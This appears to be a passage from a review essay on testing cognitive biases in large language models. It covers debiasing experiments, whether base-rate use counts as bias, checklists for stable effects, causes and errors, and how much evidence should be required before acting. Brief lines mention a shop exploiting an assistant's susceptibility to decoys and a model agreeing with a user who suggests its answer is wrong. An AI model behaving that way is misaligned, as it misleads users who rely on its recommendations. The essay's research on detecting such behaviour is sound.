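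In *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested self-help on two-answer questions in finance, medicine and law. They added sentences that favoured the wrong answer, which the table calls B. The figures show accuracy on the finance questions, which asked whether statements from US central bank meetings favoured tighter or looser policy.

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, self-help | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B, self-help |
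|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the answers are B | 88.0% | 94.0% | 84.2% | 79.6% |
| Most people think it is B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 85.6% | 82.4% |
| Severe punishment for wrongly choosing A | 52.0% | 96.0% | 90.5% | 85.2% |
| Several of these | 19.0% | 88.0% | 73.8% | 77.4% |

Self-help greatly improved GPT-4o's accuracy but lowered Llama's whenever only one sentence was added. Lyu and colleagues' own method checks the prompt sentence by sentence, identifies the suspected bias, rewrites the prompt, and repeats these steps until it finds nothing left to remove. With several added sentences, this method brought GPT-4o's accuracy to 96.0% and Llama's to 89.8%.

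Examples of biased and unbiased answers had helped GPT-4 resist misleading medical suggestions, but after the sentence about 70% of the answers, they reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 88% to 14%.

### What success and failure prove

Removing the added sentences improved GPT-4o's answers, but this does not prove that the model was biased, because the sentences contained usable information. Suppose the wording of a central banker's statement is twice as likely if the answer is A as if it is B. If 70% of the answers are B, the odds of A against B are (0.3 × 2) to 0.7, so the probability of B is 54%. A model that deleted the 70% statistic would choose A and be wrong more often than right.

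Lyu and colleagues describe this sentence's effect as availability bias, but as with the drug descriptions, it may be a sensible use of a base rate. Deleting the sentence raised GPT-4o's accuracy because the correct answer in this test was always A, whatever the sentence implied.

The threat of punishment can also justify a different choice. Suppose a model is 90% sure of A, a correct answer earns 1 point, wrongly choosing A loses 10 points, and wrongly choosing B loses nothing. Choosing A is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 points on average, and choosing B is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points. B is the better choice, although it is probably the wrong answer. Once self-help has removed the threat, the model is answering a different question, in which A is the better choice.

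When an instruction fails to reduce a bias, the result is just as hard to interpret. The instruction may be too vague to follow, or the model may be unable to recognise the bias in its own answer. In the framing tests, three models' advice still changed with the wording after they were told to ignore it, which strengthened the case for a bias because the instruction had removed an explanation other than bias. The instruction to think carefully lowered accuracy on hyperbolic discounting, but it may have worsened a real bias or there may have been no bias at all.

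*Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes asking a model that question after any answer, so the user doesn't need to know in advance which bias to look for. ChatGPT-4o could recognise omission bias, the tendency to prefer harmful inaction to harmful action, in its own output. But the question also suggests that the answer was wrong, and a model that tends to agree with its user might go along with that. A fair test would count both the correct answers the model abandons and the wrong ones it corrects.

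### Which biases are worth repairing?

The case for Thorstad's anti-Panglossian meliorism is in one respect stronger for models than for people, because many people use the same model. If 1,000 doctors each estimate a risk with independent random errors of about 10 percentage points, their average estimate will typically be off by 10 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.3 points. If they all use the estimate of a model that overstates the risk by 5 points, their average will be off by 5 points. Each doctor may be closer to the truth than before, but as a group they will consistently order too many tests.

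Biases can also let people exploit a model. A shop that knew an assistant was susceptible to decoys could list an overpriced phone just to make the assistant recommend a slightly cheaper one.

A bias in a model should also be easier to work on than one in a person. Developers can test a change on thousands of questions, undo it if it does harm, and apply it to every user at once. But results so far are mixed. If a bias comes mainly from pretraining, the most direct fix would be to change the pretraining, which may also be the most expensive option.

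Better data is enough to fix some errors. Suppose a model learned about kitchen renovations mostly from builders' advertisements and says they take seven weeks. You then give it records of 200 similar renovations that took 11 weeks on average. If it now says 11, it only needed better data. If it correctly states the average but still predicts seven weeks for your ordinary kitchen, it is misusing information it has, which is a better candidate for a cognitive bias. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad allows that some allegations of bias may amount to reminders that training data should be representative.

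A model may also have the right information but fail to work out what follows from it. In that case, more computation can help, for example by letting the model write out its reasoning or use a calculator. It doesn't always help, since longer reasoning made no reliable difference in Kraishan's tests. *The Bias is in the Details* found less bias in some larger models, but those models may know more, reason better or be more resistant to bias.

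Removing a bias can also make a model worse at other things users want. *Instructed to Bias* points out that training a model on syllogisms where logic and belief conflict might improve its logic but harm its common sense. A model that learned to disregard plausibility would be better at checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but it might be worse at noticing that a news report is probably false, or that a patient's recorded weight of 700 kilograms is probably a typing error.

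## What evidence a claim of bias should require

Developers can do harm by trying to correct a bias that isn't there. For example, a model retrained to get a perfect score on Lin and Ng's drug test could guess much less accurately. But demanding too much proof is also harmful, because people are already acting on what these models tell them.

A claim of bias needs a stable effect, the alleged cause and an actual error. The cases suggest specific checks for each.

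### Checking that the effect is stable

| Check | What it rules out | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Many scenarios and several wordings | A quirk of one story or phrase | All of Malberg and colleagues' anchoring tests use one template |
| Repeated answers and neutral rewordings | Ordinary variation | Talboy and Fuller report one choice per version in each test |
| Signed scores | Inconsistency that looks like bias | Random answers scored higher than any model on the battery's unsigned measure |
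| Statistical tests by item | False precision | One study's 40,000 conversations covered only six experiments |
| Several models and settings | A quirk of one training run | Three copies of OLMo scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias |
| A report of refusals and unreadable answers | Effects that missing data create or hide | gpt-oss-120B refused 23.8% of one set of minimal group trials |

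In *From Prompts to Constructs*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2027) describes how easily a finding can depend on wording. GPT models had seemed to share human preferences in moral dilemmas, such as saving more lives. Oh and Demberg then reversed many of these preferences by changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

A real effect should be larger than both the variation from repeating a prompt and the variation from rewording it. The size of the second depends on how the prompt is reworded. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of social stereotypes in language models, compared scores for English sentences with scores for reworded versions. On the same 92 items, the typical gap was 0.005 when a language model did the rewording, but 0.019 to 0.030 when the sentences were machine-translated into another language and back. An effect of 0.01 would look real compared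 with the first gap but like noise compared with the second. Running the test again reproduced every score exactly, so repetition alone would not have revealed any noise.

Testing by item only works with enough items. If an effect has no real direction, each item is equally likely to lean either way, and the chance that all n items lean the same way is:

2 × 0.5ⁿ

Kraishan found that restating the anchor reduced anchoring on all five items. If restating it had no effect, all five would still change in the same direction 6% of the time by chance. A two-sided sign test therefore needs at least six items, even when they all agree, to reach the usual 5% level. A battery of 30 biases needs a stricter level for each one, because at 5% about one or two would be expected to pass by chance even if none were real. Dividing the 5% by 30 raises the minimum to 11 items per bias.

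A model set to always pick the most probable next word gives almost perfectly repeatable answers, but Lin warns that this may also be the setting least like ordinary use. Researchers could run the test both with this setting and without it.

Readers can judge missing answers more easily when a study reports them. Kraishan, for example, reports leaving out 7.2% of Qwen3-Instruct's answers, mostly to anchoring questions, because the model gave a quantity such as a percentage instead of an option number. When another model scores the answers, researchers need to check that model too. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typos and informal spelling to answers that four models then judged for bias. In all 25 conditions, the noise led the judges as a group to label neutral answers as biased more often than it led them to miss real bias.

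### Checking the cause

| Check | What it rules out | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that differ only in the suspected feature | Some other difference | The Linda and Bob examples put the correct option in different positions |
| Blind prompts | Acting out a named experiment | gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3% of named textbook trials and none of the blind ones |
| New or invented content | Memorised answers | Jev was always right on the original conjunction problem and always wrong on an edited one |
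| An irrelevant sentence of similar length | Distraction | Such a sentence hardly affected exam accuracy, but a wrong expert opinion cost 20 points |
| Correct suggestions, and sources of stated reliability | Reasonable deference | Correct expert opinions raised accuracy by 35 points |
| Evidence about the process, if the claim is about a process | A human explanation for some other mechanism | Codex may have been continuing a repeated passage, not adjusting from an anchor |

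Changing a single number in a prompt can change several of the model's assumptions. Lin describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia that varied the price of a product. When the price was $8 instead of $5, the model apparently inferred that competitors' prices and past prices were different too. As a result, its willingness to buy at first rose with the price. Stating the competitors' prices would hold them fixed, but it would also draw attention to them. Gui and Toubia instead told the model what they were changing, and its answers became more plausible.

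A prompt can say that a computer chose the price at random and still be blind, because it doesn't have to name a psychology experiment. Such a prompt gives the model no reason to treat the price as informative and no famous result to reproduce.

A test can also miss a real cause. In Bose's blind framing test, the model preferred the sure option so strongly that a modest influence might not have changed its choice. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by having the model fill in a blank in a sentence many times on its own, and then again after it sees other participants' answers. The researchers vary how strongly the model prefers its usual word to the one the others gave, to look for conformity where the model is nearly undecided.

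A positive result on such a test would still be weak evidence of social pressure. As Lin points out, telling a model that everyone agrees may simply make agreeing words more probable, without anything like a person's fear of standing out. This objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that the model's answers follow the group.

### Checking that it is an error

| Check | What it rules out | Case that shows the need |
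|---|---|---|
| A stated standard of correctness | Treating every change as a mistake | The battery counts taking a risk more readily after it becomes safer as a bias |
| A defended baseline | An error that depends on how the researcher counts | Merging the drug labels moves the "unbiased" rate from 20% to 50% |
| Proof that the cue is irrelevant or that the model overuses it | Sensible learning from evidence | The misleading code tests measured the harm from wrong code but not the benefit of correct code |
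| An answer to the best innocent explanation | A reasonable response to the task | Three models' advice still followed the framing after an instruction to ignore it |

Kraishan treats as irrelevant whatever "the bias literature identifies as normatively irrelevant". But psychologists dispute parts of that literature, and even when they agree that something is a bias in people, the reason for calling it one may not apply to a model. Malberg and colleagues test for optimism bias by asking how likely an event is for an abstract person (the control) and for the model itself (the treatment). If the event were a broken leg, the model would be right to give itself a lower chance, because it has no legs.

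Researchers should work out the right answer, or the right relation between two answers, before they run the test. They can easily collect thousands of answers from a model, so someone who picks the standard afterwards can probably find one that the model has violated.

When a cue carries some information, the researcher also needs to know how far it should move the answer, as in the church tower example. Often nobody can calculate that, but the researcher can still test for bias by varying the reliability of the source.

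### How the cases do

The next table applies six of these checks to ten results. "Passed" means the alleged bias survived the check, and "failed" means it didn't or the study's design left the problem in place. "Mixed" means the outcome differs between parts of the study. "Misuse shown" covers both proving irrelevance or overuse and answering innocent explanations.

| Case | Many scenarios | Clean pair | Disguised test | Rival causes excluded | Defended standard | Misuse shown |
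|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card selection, Chinchilla (Dasgupta and colleagues) | passed | passed | passed | not run | passed | not run |
| Drug labels (Lin and Ng) | passed | failed | passed | failed | failed | failed |
| Misleading code (Jones and Steinhardt) | passed | failed | passed | mixed | passed | not run |
| Linda and Bob (Jiang and colleagues) | passed | failed | passed | failed | passed | passed |
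| Asch, named prompts (Bose) | failed | passed | failed | not run | passed | failed |
| Framing, 2023 (Talboy and Fuller) | failed | passed | failed | failed | mixed | not run |
| Framed advice (Zhang and colleagues) | passed | mixed | passed | mixed | passed | passed |
| Medical suggestions (Schmidgall and colleagues) | passed | passed | passed | not run | passed | not run |
| Sources of stated reliability, Qwen3 32B (Ravikiran and Vohra) | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed |
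| Management battery (Malberg and colleagues) | passed | mixed | passed | mixed | mixed | not run |

Most of the ten studies used many scenarios and avoided naming the experiment. Only three showed that the model misused the cue, so Thorstad's complaint that researchers don't prove overuse applies well beyond the code experiment he was criticizing. A study that uses many scenarios can still have a weakness. Schmidgall and colleagues, for example, used 1,273 exam questions but only one sentence for each bias.

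Only one result passes every check, and the error it shows has no textbook name. Qwen3 dropped about as many correct answers to follow a source that was usually wrong as to follow one that was usually right. The model might do better if it could reason before answering, but the result is still stronger evidence of a systematic error than most reports of well-known biases.

A gap in the table weakens the evidence for a bias, but it doesn't show that the model is unbiased. Chinchilla, for example, may well have matched the words in the rule, but Dasgupta and colleagues didn't test for that.

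### Four grades of claim

Many disputes about bias come from evidence for a modest claim appearing under the heading of a stronger one.

| Claim | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The output shifts | A difference between two prompts that exceeds the difference between repeated answers | Adding a misleading function lowered Codex's accuracy |
| The model is prompt-sensitive | Changes under rewordings that shouldn't matter, in no particular direction | In *BiAxisBias*, answers changed in 10.5% of cases across wordings and 6.25% across repeats |
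| The model has this bias | A consistent direction, the alleged cause and a defended standard | Three models gave more discouraging advice when a prompt mentioned failure |
| The bias matters in use | Realistic prompts and a measured cost to users | None of the ten results in the previous table |

Kraishan defines bias as "susceptibility to the manipulation, not a judgment about the quality" of either answer. Bias in this sense means that the output shifts. That is worth measuring, but it doesn't support the conclusion that a model with a higher score makes worse decisions.

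The fourth claim doesn't always require the third. If a medical chatbot gives different advice to two patients with the same odds, the difference matters to them even if each answer was defensible. And a genuine bias may hardly matter if it appears only in prompts that nobody sends. *Cognitive bias in large language models* argues that laboratory results show what a model can do, but not whether there is a significant threat in practice.

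Thorstad also points out there that bias can trade off against other things we want, such as consistency under small changes. The usual formula for the error of an estimate makes this precise:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Whether a bias matters can depend on who is using the model. Suppose one model overestimates hospital waiting times by 2 days on average, with a standard deviation of 3 days. Its average squared error is 4 + 9 = 13. Another model has no bias but a standard deviation of 5 days, so its average squared error is 25. A patient who asks once should prefer the biased model, but a planner who averages 25 independent estimates should prefer the unbiased one, because averaging reduces the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. The biased model's average squared error is then 4 + 9/25 = 4.36, and the unbiased model's is 25/25 = 1.

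### What published standards ask for

Researchers in psychology and machine learning have proposed their own standards. Lin's is the most relevant to claims of bias. His dual-validity framework uses psychological measurement to determine what a score means and causal inference to determine whether the experiment supports the conclusion about cause and effect. A bias test needs both, because the same answer is the measurement and the outcome of the experiment.

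Lin requires stronger evidence for stronger claims. Someone who uses a model as a tool, for example to sort comments by topic, mainly has to show that it does the task accurately and reliably. Describing the model's own behaviour in psychological terms requires evidence that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Saying that the model simulates people requires a comparison with human data that holds up when the format changes. The most demanding claim is that studying the model shows how human thinking works, which requires evidence about the model's internal processes.

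Reliability comes first in this framework because an unreliable score can't predict anything well. The correlation between a score and some other measure can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. In Lin's example, a test with a reliability of 0.40 can't correlate above √0.40, or about 0.63, with even a perfectly measured outcome. But a reliable score may still be wrong, because a model that learned a slant from its training text will reproduce it every time.

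A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. These percentages are rough because reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately. The paper's checklist includes controlling for unrelated skills, testing for contamination, and checking whether a model's errors come from something other than the ability under test.

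Agreement between different tests of the same bias is evidence that they are valid. The results for anchoring are not encouraging so far, because Bose found an anchoring index of zero for facts the model knew and almost one for invented quantities. Agreement can also mislead, since two bias tests might agree only because larger models do better on both. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar problem with benchmark scores, where a common method for extracting abilities often ends up measuring the size of the model.

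Researchers can also check a claim of bias by comparing a model's test scores with its behaviour elsewhere. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the values a model expresses in multiple-choice tests often differ from those it expresses in conversations with people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues) checked human tests of sexism, racism and morality on 17 models and found only moderate reliability when the items and prompts varied, which is a problem whatever the scores mean.

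Researchers have also offered more practical guidance. *Machine Psychology* (2023) proposed studying models' emerging abilities with methods from psychology. According to Ye and colleagues, Hagendorff and colleagues later recommended generating new test items, using several versions of each task and shuffling the answer options. Vaugrante and colleagues added that researchers should avoid cherry-picking and record the model version and the date. Löhn and colleagues set out seven requirements, including reliability, validity and keeping test items out of training data, and found that 25 published studies often overlooked them.

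These standards largely agree on varied prompts, protection against contamination, proper statistics and full reporting. They differ on how to run the model. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend settings that make answers repeatable and prompts that bring out a model's best performance. These choices suit a study of what a model can do, but a study of what users will see should use ordinary prompts and settings, even if the results are messier.

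The larger gap is that neither Lin's framework nor Bean and colleagues' checklist includes a step for deciding whether a changed answer is wrong. They would have caught most of the problems with stability and cause, but a test could satisfy both and still count a sensible use of base rates as a bias. Lin also thinks it is a mistake to start from human measures. That objection applies to anxiety scores, which mean little unless the model has something like anxiety. It conflicts less with Thorstad's surrogate account when the bias is in the output, because an estimate that follows a random number is wrong whatever produced it.

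### Who has to prove what

Thorstad puts the burden of proving overuse on whoever claims bias. That is a fair rule for what we may conclude, because they made the claim and because the cases show how often an explanation other than bias was available.

This standard is too strict as a rule for deciding when to act. A patient who gets discouraging advice because of how they worded a question can't wait for researchers to agree on a theory of framing. If nobody may act until every check is complete, harmful behaviour will continue, and a company could use the missing proof as an excuse. But a loose standard would also do harm, because developers would remove useful habits and spend effort that could have gone to real errors.

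A hospital or company deciding whether to change a model doesn't need to settle the question as a scientist would. Let p be the probability that the behaviour is an error, B the benefit of the change if it is, and L the loss if the behaviour was reasonable after all. The change is worthwhile on average when:

p > L ÷ (B + L)

Suppose a hospital could rewrite patients' questions so that they always state both the chance of success and the chance of failure. If the benefit when the bias is real is ten times the harm when it isn't, the change is worthwhile when the probability that the bias is real is above 9%. Training the model to disregard doctors' suggestions is riskier, because the suggestions are often right. If the potential harm is three times the potential benefit, that probability has to be above 75%. A change that would do little harm and is easy to undo needs only modest evidence,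 and the hospital can make it without declaring that the model has a bias.

In other respects, the hospital needs more evidence than the scientist. It has to know how its own version of the model behaves with its own patients' questions, and it can't learn this from a published average over seven models. It also has to test again after each update, since Lin notes that evidence of reliability expires with each new version.

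People who defend the models should also provide evidence, because an innocent explanation is a claim about what the model is doing, and it makes predictions. If Chinchilla turned cards to gain information, its choices should change with how common the cards are. If the drug classifier follows base rates, changing the share of negative examples in its training should change the odds it assigns by a known factor. If a model's deference is a reasonable response to reliable sources, the model should stop deferring when the prompt describes the source as usually wrong.

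Ravikiran and Vohra ran that last test, and the explanation held for Gemma 4 but not for Qwen3. Anyone who uses an explanation to defend a model against a claim of bias therefore needs to test it on that model, even if it already shows that people don't have the bias.

Claims about bias should also avoid explanations that fit any result. In a footnote to *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad suggests that the limited success of attempts to remove anchoring weakly supports the view that it wasn't a bias. But a real bias can also be hard to remove. If removing the anchoring made the answers less accurate, that would be stronger evidence, because it would suggest that the model had been using the anchor sensibly.

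A claim that a model is free of a bias needs checks of the same kind. Lin cites a study by Strachan and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B beat both people and GPT-4 at recognising social blunders. The model tended to answer that characters didn't know things, which happened to be correct. When the researchers changed the stories so that a character probably did know, the model didn't adjust its answers. A convincing test for the absence of a bias should include a condition in which the answer ought to change. Jhang's anchoring test did this by attributing the same numbers to a reliable source.
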